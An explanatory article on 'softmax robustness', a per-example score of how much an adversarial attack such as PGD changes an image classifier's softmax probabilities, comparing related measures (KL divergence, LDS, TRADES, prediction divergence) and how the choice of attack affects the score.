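# Softmax robustness: scoring how far an adversarial attack moves a classifier's prediction on each example

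## What are softmax outputs, adversarial examples and label flips?

Softmax robustness is a score for one input to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. It measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change when someone alters the input, within a stated limit, to cause a mistake. A smaller change means the classifier is more robust on that input. The name is not standard, and researchers have measured similar quantities under other names. Computing any of them requires an attack to produce the altered input and a function to turn the classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Much of the research on attacks reports only how often the predicted class changes, without using the probabilities.

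### Logits and softmax

A classifier is a function. It takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one number per class. These raw numbers are the logits, z₁ to zₖ for k classes, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most networks pass them through the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

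Every pᵢ is positive and they sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities, even when they don't match how often the network is right. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives softmax outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Adding the same constant c to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Each exponential becomes exp(zᵢ + c) = exp(c) · exp(zᵢ), and the factor exp(c) cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, although the ranking of the classes stays the same. This sensitivity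 to scale causes problems for the score later on.

Networks also differ in how confident their softmax outputs usually are. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that robust networks have a confidence of 60 to 70% on correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The confidence of ordinary networks is often 95% or more, they report.

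### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, to change the classifier's prediction. The limit is defined by a norm, which measures the size of the alteration δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the set of all valid inputs within that limit, any of which the attacker may choose.

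The size of δ is the largest change to any one pixel value under the L∞ norm, and its Euclidean length under the L2 norm.

Salvatore and colleagues note that the most common setting for CIFAR-10 is L∞ with ε = 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is usually divided by 255 to give a number between 0 and 1. The attacker may therefore change every value by up to 8 of those 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. People often cannot see the difference. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard image network, WideResNet-28-10, which classified 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at this ε.

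Results at one norm and budget do not carry over to another. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, draws on a public leaderboard with 98 CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 at an L2 budget of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But an L2 attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, while an L∞ attacker can change it by at most 8/255, or about 0.03.

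A norm is also not a good model of what people see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the norm ball as a threat model that makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible, but "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Some budgets are too large to be meaningful. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) criticised a claim of 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

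### Projected gradient descent

The threat model says which alterations count, and an attacker still has to find a harmful one. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes that the attacker can read the network's weights, and it needs a loss, normally the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network puts on the true class. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower this loss. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.)

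For an L∞ budget the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Take a step. Add a small amount α to each value with a positive gradient and subtract α from each value with a negative one.
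4. Project back into the budget. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original, or out of the valid range, goes to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Written on one line, with Π for the projection and y for the true class:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a colour value that is originally 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Suppose the random start moves it to 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection sets back to 128. The value then stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign.

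Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately. Close to the original image, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of gradient times change. The attacker therefore raises the loss most by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. All 3,072 terms then have the same sign and add up to ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This total can be large even though each term is tiny, which is how a 3% change can do so much damage. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes that full step once.

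Repetition helps because the straight-line approximation is accurate only for small changes to the image. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the budget fixed at ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a better search lowered the same network's accuracy from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

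They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up only partly. Croce and Hein later traced some large overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

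### Choosing a goal for the attack

PGD as described is untargeted, meaning that it accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack lowers the loss on one chosen class instead of raising the loss on the true class. Targeting can help even attackers who would accept any mistake, because they can try each candidate class in turn and keep whatever works. Croce and Hein compared the untargeted form of one of their attacks with a form that tries nine targets per image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form caused the classifier to misclassify more images in 35 of 36 comparisons. One CIFAR-10 model classified 49.40% of images correctly under the untargeted form and 37.54% under the targeted form.

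Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, look for the worst error within ε, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that produces any error. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) defines the minimum-norm problem as minimising the size of the perturbation δ, subject to the true class scoring lower than the highest-scoring other class. The size of the true minimum is the input margin, the distance from the image to the nearest change of class.

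Their own algorithm finds such a δ by adjusting the budget ε after each step. It takes a projected gradient step within the current ε, then shrinks ε if the classifier gets the image wrong and enlarges it if not. The image moves back and forth across the boundary between classes by smaller and smaller amounts, and the algorithm keeps the smallest successful perturbation. One run per image is enough to calculate the accuracy under attack at every budget, by counting the images whose smallest perturbation falls below that budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε.

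The two families of attack affect the output probabilities differently. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, where the two largest logits are nearly equal and the softmax output therefore splits almost evenly between two classes. PGD continues until it runs out of rounds, and often ends at a confident wrong answer. The probabilities for the same image on the same network can therefore change modestly under a minimum-norm attack and hugely under PGD.

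### Counting label flips

A label flip is a change in the top-ranked class between the original and the attacked input. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that an attack flips. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by the whole dataset and count an image that the classifier already had wrong as a success at distance zero, so one minus their success rate is the accuracy under attack. For the network of Mądry and colleagues under 20 steps of PGD, the whole-dataset rate is 54.2%, while the rate among images initially classified correctly is about 47.5%, assuming the attack corrected no mistakes.

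Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget. Evaluators can't try every point in a 3,072-dimensional region, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. A single harmful perturbation proves that an input is not robust, but a better attack might find one that this attack missed. The result is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

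The bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two PGD variants, a minimum-norm attack and a random search that needs no gradients. It counts an attack on an image as successful if any of the four succeeds. When they ran it in 2020 on 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and one model for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. *VanillaBench* still describes AutoAttack, in 2026, as a widely accepted evaluation protocol.

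A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a certificate rather than an attack. Zhao describes a certificate as a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the set changes the prediction. Croce and Hein cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for one digit classifier, close to the upper bound of 93.96% found with AutoAttack. Certificates are often conservative, however, and may not cover inputs that are in fact robust.

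### What a yes or no leaves out

Counting label flips gives a usable average over thousands of images, but only one bit of information about a single image. Suppose an attack at 8/255 lowers the probability on the correct class from 0.99 to 0.97 for one photograph and from 0.95 to 0.51 for another. Neither label flips, so both photographs count as survivors, although the second came close to changing class. Similarly, in a two-class problem, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 and a drop from 0.99 to 0.01 each count as one flip.

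The minimum-norm distance recovers some of this by measuring how much the input must change before the label flips, which separates an image that flips at 9/255 from one that doesn't flip until 30/255. Softmax robustness keeps the budget fixed and is one minus the distance between the softmax outputs before and after the attack, so the photograph that dropped to 0.51 scores lower than the one that stayed at 0.97.

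## How is the score computed for one example?

Write p for the classifier's softmax output on the original input x, and q for its softmax output on the attacked input x + δ. Each is a list of k probabilities. The softmax difference D is the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

D(x) = ½ ( |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ| )

Softmax robustness is R(x) = 1 − D(x). The sum in D(x) is halved because it counts moved probability twice, once in the class it leaves and once in the class it enters. D(x) is therefore the total probability that moves between classes. It is 0 when the output doesn't change and approaches 1 when almost all the probability moves to classes that had almost none.

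The computation has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on x and store p.
2. Attack x under a stated norm and budget ε, and keep the altered input.
3. Run the classifier on the altered input to get q.
4. Halve the sum of the absolute differences to get D, and subtract D from 1 to get R.

Ideally, D would be the largest distance that any perturbation within the budget can cause. A real attack may only find a smaller distance, so the measured R, like accuracy under attack, is only an upper bound on its worst-case value.

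### A worked example

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 0, and an attack changes them to 3.0, 2.8 and 0.2.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Exponentials | 54.60 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 62.99 |
| Clean softmax (p) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Attacked logits | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | |
| Exponentials | 20.09 | 16.44 | 1.22 | 37.75 |
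| Attacked softmax (q) | 0.532 | 0.436 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Change | −0.335 | +0.318 | +0.016 | 0 |

The absolute changes add up to about 0.67, so D is about 0.335 and R is about 0.665. Class 1 still has the highest probability, so the attack would count as a failure if we measured only label flips. But the logit margin has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, and class 1's lead in probability has shrunk from 0.75 to 0.10.

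### Other ways to measure the change

Total variation is one of several possible measures. The table gives each measure's range for k classes and its value in the worked example, assuming class 1 is the true class.

| Measure | Range | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the originally predicted class | −(1 − 1/k) to 1 | 0.335 |
| Drop in the true class | −1 to 1 | 0.335 |
| Largest change in any one class | 0 to 1 | 0.335 |
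| Total variation distance (D) | 0 to 1 | 0.335 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 to √2 (about 1.41) | 0.46 |
| KL divergence, clean to attacked | 0 to infinity | 0.26 nats |
| KL divergence, attacked to clean | 0 to infinity | 0.33 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69) nats | 0.07 nats |

The first four values agree only because no class other than class 1 lost probability. The drop in the originally predicted class's probability doesn't measure movement among the other classes. If an attack turns (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) into (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), the drop is 0 while D is 0.30. The drop can also be negative. If the classifier already misclassifies an image, PGD may increase its confidence in the wrong class, because PGD raises the loss on the true class.

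The score can instead measure the drop in the true class's probability, which requires a label. *OTI* (2026), which proposes a measure of how vulnerable an image is to attack, prints this probability for the benign and adversarial versions of its example images, so a reader can subtract one from the other. On correctly classified images, the result is the same as the drop in the predicted class. On a misclassified image, the true-class probability may start at 0.02, so it can drop by at most 0.02 and the image looks robust. This version of the score should therefore exclude images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

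The largest change in any one class's score is related to a definition by Katz and colleagues that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) adopts. A classifier is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region if, for any two inputs there at most δ apart, the score of every class differs by less than ε. (Here ε limits the change in the output, not the input.) This is a yes-or-no property of a whole region, but the same comparison between a single input and its attacked version gives a number, the largest change. That number does not depend on how many classes changed. If two classes lose 0.2 each and two others gain 0.2 each, the largest change is 0.2 and D is 0.4.

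Total variation doesn't depend on where the lost probability goes. If the top class in a ten-class problem loses 0.30, D is 0.30 whether one rival receives all of it or the other nine share it equally. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, is 0.42 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so it is larger when the shift is concentrated. Its maximum is √2, so one minus the distance can fall as low as −0.41. Dividing the distance by √2 before subtracting keeps the result between 0 and 1.

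The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from clean to attacked is

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the worked example the three terms are 0.423, −0.154 and −0.011, which add up to 0.258. Each term is weighted by the clean probability, so the result depends mostly on the classes that had high probability before the attack. KL has no upper limit. With two classes, a fall in the top probability from 0.99 to 0.01 gives 4.5 nats and a fall from 0.99 to 0.0001 gives 9.1, while D only rises from 0.98 to 0.99. KL is also asymmetric, so swapping the two outputs in the worked example gives a different value, 0.33 nats. A small KL in either direction guarantees a small D, because D is never more than √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality). In the worked example that limit is 0.36.

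Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and bounded. It is the average of two KL divergences, one from p to the midpoint of p and q, and one from q to the same midpoint.

The measures that use all the classes don't account for what the classes mean. Moving 0.3 of the probability from one dog breed to another counts as much as moving 0.3 from a stop sign to a speed limit sign.

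### What the name covers

No known paper defines a score under the exact name "softmax robustness". The name describes a family of measures, and researchers have no standard for choosing among them, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the attack, norm, budget and distance used. The reader also needs to know whether the value is R, which rises with robustness, or a distance such as D, which rises with fragility, because some authors report the distance itself.

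Several papers use similar words for other quantities. *Distribution-restrained Softmax Loss for the Model Robustness* (2023) probably has the closest title, but it studies how the softmax values of the wrong classes affect a model's robustness and defines no score of this kind. The "softmax estimator" in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) involves no attack. It uses the softmax output on the clean input to estimate how well the prediction would hold up under random noise, and the paper finds that this estimate is poor in practice.

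"Probabilistic robustness" is also easy to confuse with softmax robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it as the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds, and robustness as its complement, much as R is the complement of D. In both papers the probability is a share of perturbations, each of which either flips the label or doesn't, whereas softmax robustness uses the classifier's output probabilities and a single perturbation.

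Another common practice uses only the softmax output on the attacked input. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) describe researchers using this output to judge the strength of an adversarial example, and argue that it is a poor indicator. This practice also ignores the model's prediction on the original input.

### Local distributional smoothness

The idea of scoring an input by the worst change in its output distribution is at least as old as 2015, and it did not begin as a security measure. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples well and does badly on new ones. They reasoned that the outputs of good models tend to vary smoothly with the input. To measure this they defined local distributional smoothness, or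 LDS:

LDS(x) = − max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ), over all r with L2 norm at most ε

The search over r maximises the divergence to find the direction in which the output is most sensitive. The LDS is the negative of this maximum divergence, so training maximises the LDS to make the divergence as small as possible. The full training objective is the average log-probability of the correct labels plus a constant times the average LDS.

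The formula doesn't use the true label, because it compares the model's predictions before and after the attack. Miyato and colleagues therefore called the method virtual adversarial training and used it on unlabelled images as well. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they trained with only 100 labelled images plus 58,900 unlabelled ones and got a test error of 2.33%. A plain network, which could learn only from the labelled images, had an error of 21.98%. With labels for the whole training set, the errors were much closer, at 0.64% for virtual adversarial training, 0.71% for adversarial training with an L2 limit and 1.11% for the plain network.

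To find the worst r, Miyato and colleagues start with a random direction, compute the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance along it, and scale the result to length ε. They don't compute the gradient at r = 0 because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. They justify this method with a second-order approximation of KL near the input, and one round was enough in their experiments.

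A high LDS does not prove that a classifier is good. At the start of training, the networks gave nearly uniform probabilities around each input, so the average LDS was close to zero, its best possible value. It then fell quickly under ordinary training and slowly under virtual adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues also warn that other methods can reach a high LDS by smoothing the model everywhere, which reduces accuracy.

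Later papers drop the minus sign. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019), for example, defines LDS as the divergence itself. If the attack in the worked example had found the worst perturbation, the LDS would be −0.26 in the original convention and 0.26 in this one. A higher score is therefore better in the original convention but worse in this one.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, also includes the search for r as an attack, called the Virtual Adversarial Method. It maximises the KL divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one and, according to its description, isn't intended to cause misclassification. A user can run it to get a KL version of the score, but even if the label doesn't change, it may still change under an attack designed to cause misclassification.

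### The KL term in TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used a similar comparison to defend classifiers against attack. They split the robust error (one minus the robust accuracy) into two parts. The natural error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of a decision boundary.

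Both errors count yes-or-no events, so they give gradient descent nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues replace them with a smooth upper bound, and from it derive the loss of their training method, TRADES:

loss = L( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max L( f(x), f(x′) ), over all x′ within ε of x

Here f(x) is the model's output, y is the true label and L is a loss such as cross-entropy. The first term is for accuracy, and the second penalises the largest difference an attack can cause between the outputs on the original and attacked images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training instead compares the attacked output with the true label.

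The original paper leaves L general and gives cross-entropy as its example. *PRBench* and *THAT* (2021), which proposes a rival training method, both describe the second term as a KL divergence. The same x′ maximises both, because the cross-entropy between p and q equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on x′. But the resulting scores differ by that entropy. In the worked example it is 0.44 nats, so the cross-entropy would be 0.44 for an unchanged prediction and 0.70 after the attack, while KL starts at 0 and rises to 0.26.

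The direction of the KL divergence also varies. Zhang and colleagues note that one can swap f(x) and f(x′) in the second term, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it from attacked to clean. "The TRADES divergence" for the worked example could therefore mean 0.26 or 0.33. *THAT* also objects that the KL divergence sums over every class, so on datasets with many classes, the many classes with small probabilities can dominate the total.

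In TRADES, as in virtual adversarial training, the gradient is zero at the starting point. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise, scaled by 0.001, to the image before running PGD to increase the difference between the two outputs.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (close to 8/255), they raised 1/λ, the weight on the second term, from 0.1 to 5. The network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 56.6% under PGD, against 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. So training a network to keep its outputs stable also prevents many label flips. But these experiments compare whole networks, so they can't show whether the images with the smallest divergence within one network are also the hardest to flip.

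Zhang and colleagues also give a toy case in which stability and accuracy conflict. The inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. The perfectly accurate classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, since every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. If it also assigns the same probabilities to every input, R = 1 everywhere, including on the half that it gets wrong, so average R should be reported alongside accuracy.

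The KL term is still in use. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods, including MART, which multiplies the term by one minus the probability of the true class. This gives more weight to images the network is unsure about or gets wrong. *PRBench* also introduces KL-PGD, a variant designed to separate the effect of the attack's objective from that of the training loss. It uses KL to find the attacked image and then trains on the ordinary label loss.

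### The prediction-divergence metric

The closest published relative of R as an evaluation score is probably the metric of Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*. They objected that accuracy under attack depends heavily on which attack the evaluator picks, and they wanted a number that belongs to the model. Their metric is the reciprocal of the largest divergence within the budget:

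ψ(x) = 1 / max KL( P(x) ‖ P(x + δ) )

High values of ψ indicate robustness, as with R, but ψ has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the output never changes. Yu and colleagues find the maximum by running gradient ascent directly on the KL divergence.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a small convolutional network had a ψ of 58.3 with no defence, 86.5 with a training penalty on large input gradients and 182.6 with adversarial training. Its accuracy under 30 steps of PGD rose in the same order, from 0% to 16.0% and 39.6%. ψ was more useful where accuracy under PGD was misleading. With defensive distillation, the network had 72.3% accuracy under PGD, higher than with adversarial training, but its ψ was only 60.5, about the same as with no defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Yu and colleagues explain that distillation makes the gradients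 of the softmax and cross-entropy vanish, which is a form of gradient masking.

That success doesn't carry over directly to R, because their final metric computes P with another normalisation instead of softmax. They replaced softmax because multiplying all the logits by a constant changed the softmax version of ψ without changing any label. The new normalisation divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, adds 1 to each, and divides by the sum. The change probably also explains why their gradient ascent worked on the distilled network, since the gradient no longer had to pass through the softmax.

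The replacement greatly changes the score. In the worked example, the clean output becomes (0.444, 0.333, 0.222) and the attacked output becomes (0.400, 0.387, 0.213). The KL divergence between them falls from 0.26 to 0.0064 nats, so ψ would rise from 3.9 to about 156 if this were the worst perturbation. Unlike a softmax output, P also changes when the same constant is added to every logit.

Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that ψ doesn't work across datasets, although they present it as a uniform way to evaluate different models. An undefended ImageNet model had a ψ of about 170,000, more than 900 times that of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 4.6%, compared with 38.7% for the CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet model did face a larger attack budget, 16/255 instead of 8/255. The number of classes is a likely cause of the mismatch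 between ψ and accuracy. With 1,000 classes, the normalisation gives each class a probability of at most about 0.002 unless most of the logits are strongly negative, and the divergence between two such flat outputs is tiny.

The formula gives a ψ for each input, but Yu and colleagues report one value per model. Their estimates from batches of 1,000 images deviated by less than 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. Because ψ is a reciprocal, a single very stable image can dominate an average of ψ over individual images. If 99 images have a worst-case divergence of 0.5 nats and one has 0.0001, their ψ values are 2 and 10,000, and the average is 102. In an average of R over 100 images, no single image can change the result by more than 0.01.

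## How much does the score depend on the attack?

Once we have p and q, the definition of D leaves nothing open, but q comes from a search, and the search can fail. Let D* be the largest softmax difference that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

D*(x) = max D(x, δ), over all δ of size at most ε

An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so the measured D is a lower bound on D*, and the measured R is an upper bound on the worst-case value, R* = 1 − D*. If the attack misses the worst perturbation, the input looks more robust than it is, and no attack can cause the opposite error.

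Suppose an attack gives R = 0.30 for one photograph and R = 0.95 for another. The first is certainly fragile, because the attack found a perturbation that moves 70% of its probability. The second may be robust, or the attack may have failed on it. Because D never exceeds 1, a measured D of 0.98 is at most 0.02 too low, but one of 0.05 could be 0.95 too low. High values of R therefore need to be tested with the strongest attacks, and only a mathematical proof could bound R* from below.

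### Budget, steps and restarts

Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so D* can't fall as ε grows. If the measured D falls, the attack came less close to D* at the larger ε.

But the order of the scores can change with ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to rank 30 published robust models by accuracy at ten values of ε. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places under the L2 norm, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. The study ranked models rather than images, but two images could also change places as ε changes, and scores at a single ε can't reveal this.

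The effect of steps and restarts varies greatly between networks. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested two defences on MNIST that need little compute: logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of different unaltered images more similar. They compared these with adversarial training under PGD, with a budget of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

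| Steps | Step size | Restarts | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.55 | 1 | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 | 50 | 1 | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

The second row uses both more steps and larger ones, so it doesn't separate their effects. The last row changes only the number of restarts. An evaluator who ran only the first row's attack would have wrongly concluded that logit squeezing provides real robustness. A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, wouldn't have corrected that mistake, because it left the accuracy at 54.1%.

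Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts on single images. Mądry and colleagues had found tightly clustered losses, but in these plots PGD reached a high loss on some images only from a good starting point. A score from one random start on such an image depends largely on where the attack happens to start.

### Target class and objective

An attacker can flip a label by reaching only the easiest wrong class, but a different class may give the largest D. If the clean output is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), moving all the probability to class 2 gives a D of 0.60, while moving it all to class 3 gives 0.95. An untargeted attack will usually push the prediction toward class 2 because its logit is already close to the top. Targeted attacks toward unlikely classes are therefore worth running, even though the label would flip without them.

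The quantity that the attack maximises matters too. Suppose the clean output is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), class 1 is the true class, and the budget allows three other outputs:

- A: (0.10, 0.10, 0.80)
- B: (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005)
- C: (0.09, 0.46, 0.45)

In the table, y is the true class and "max" is the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Objective | Formula | A | B | C | Largest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
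| Cross-entropy | −ln q_y | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.41 | C |
| Logit margin, reversed | z_max − z_y | 2.08 | −7.60 | 1.63 | A |
| Probability margin | q_max − q_y | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.37 | A |
| KL, clean to attacked | KL(p‖q) | 1.34 | 2.95 | 0.74 | B |
| Softmax difference | D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.41 | A |

A perfect attack on KL would end at B, where the label hasn't changed and the network is more confident in it than before. KL is large there because class 2 has lost almost all of its probability. A perfect attack on cross-entropy would end at C, where D is only 0.41. The two margins agree with D in this example, but they won't always, because neither depends on the clean output.

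Cross-entropy suits the variant of the score that measures the drop in the true class's probability. It rises exactly when that probability falls, so a perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy also maximizes the drop. PGD with sign steps follows the same path for both objectives, apart from rounding errors, because their gradients are positive multiples of each other.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared attack objectives on 29 leading robust models. They point out that the cross-entropy gradient raises every wrong class in proportion to its probability, which can spread the attack over too many directions. The logit margin raises only the strongest wrong class. Their own objective is the probability margin, whose gradient is a weighted mix of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy gradients.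 With 100 steps of PGD, it gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model, 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points below the next-best objective. Cross-entropy was sometimes much weaker. One CIFAR-10 model had 74.96% accuracy under cross-entropy and 69.49% under the probability margin.

These comparisons count label flips, so they don't show which objective moves the softmax output furthest. The direct approach is to maximise D itself. This search has to start away from the original image, as the searches in virtual adversarial training and TRADES do. Its gradients also pass through the softmax, where they can vanish, so it shouldn't be the only attack.

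A minimum-norm attack is a poor choice for this score because it stops near the decision boundary. If a three-class network starts at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its output at the boundary is about (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). D is then about 0.485 whether the boundary is 1/255 or 7/255 away, so it is a poor measure of how far the prediction could move with the rest of the budget. AutoAttack has a similar limitation because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks has flipped the label. Scionis and colleagues counted 192 queries (forward and backward passes) for AutoAttack on one model with zero robust accuracy under L∞, and 6,691 on one of the most robust models.

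### Defensive distillation

Some networks that are not robust have gradients that mislead attacks, a condition called gradient masking. The classic example is defensive distillation, which trains one network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then trains a second at the same temperature, using the first network's softened probabilities as labels. The second network learns to compensate for the division, so when the division is dropped at test time, its logits are about T times larger than normal.

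Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, compared an ordinary MNIST network with one distilled at temperature T = 100. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. An existing attack by Papernot and colleagues, which changes a limited number of pixels to make the network predict a chosen class, succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network.

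That attack followed the gradients of the logits and treated all changes in them as equally important. But raising a logit from −100 to −90 barely changes the softmax output, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change it a lot. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the gradients of the softmax output instead, first dividing the logits by T because they were so large that the gradients vanished. After they also changed the rule for choosing pixels, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection.

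The error in R could be almost total. Two logits that differ by 5 on an ordinary network might differ by 500 on a distilled one. The weaker class then has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The computed softmax gradient is also zero, so an attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged. R comes out as 1, even though a working attack might switch the prediction to another class with near-total confidence.

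### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is even more relevant, because it trained networks on something very close to what R measures. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the distance between the logits for the original and attacked versions of an image:

loss = L( f(x), y ) + λ · distance( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of logits, δ is the perturbation that an attack finds during training, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The claimed accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255 was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

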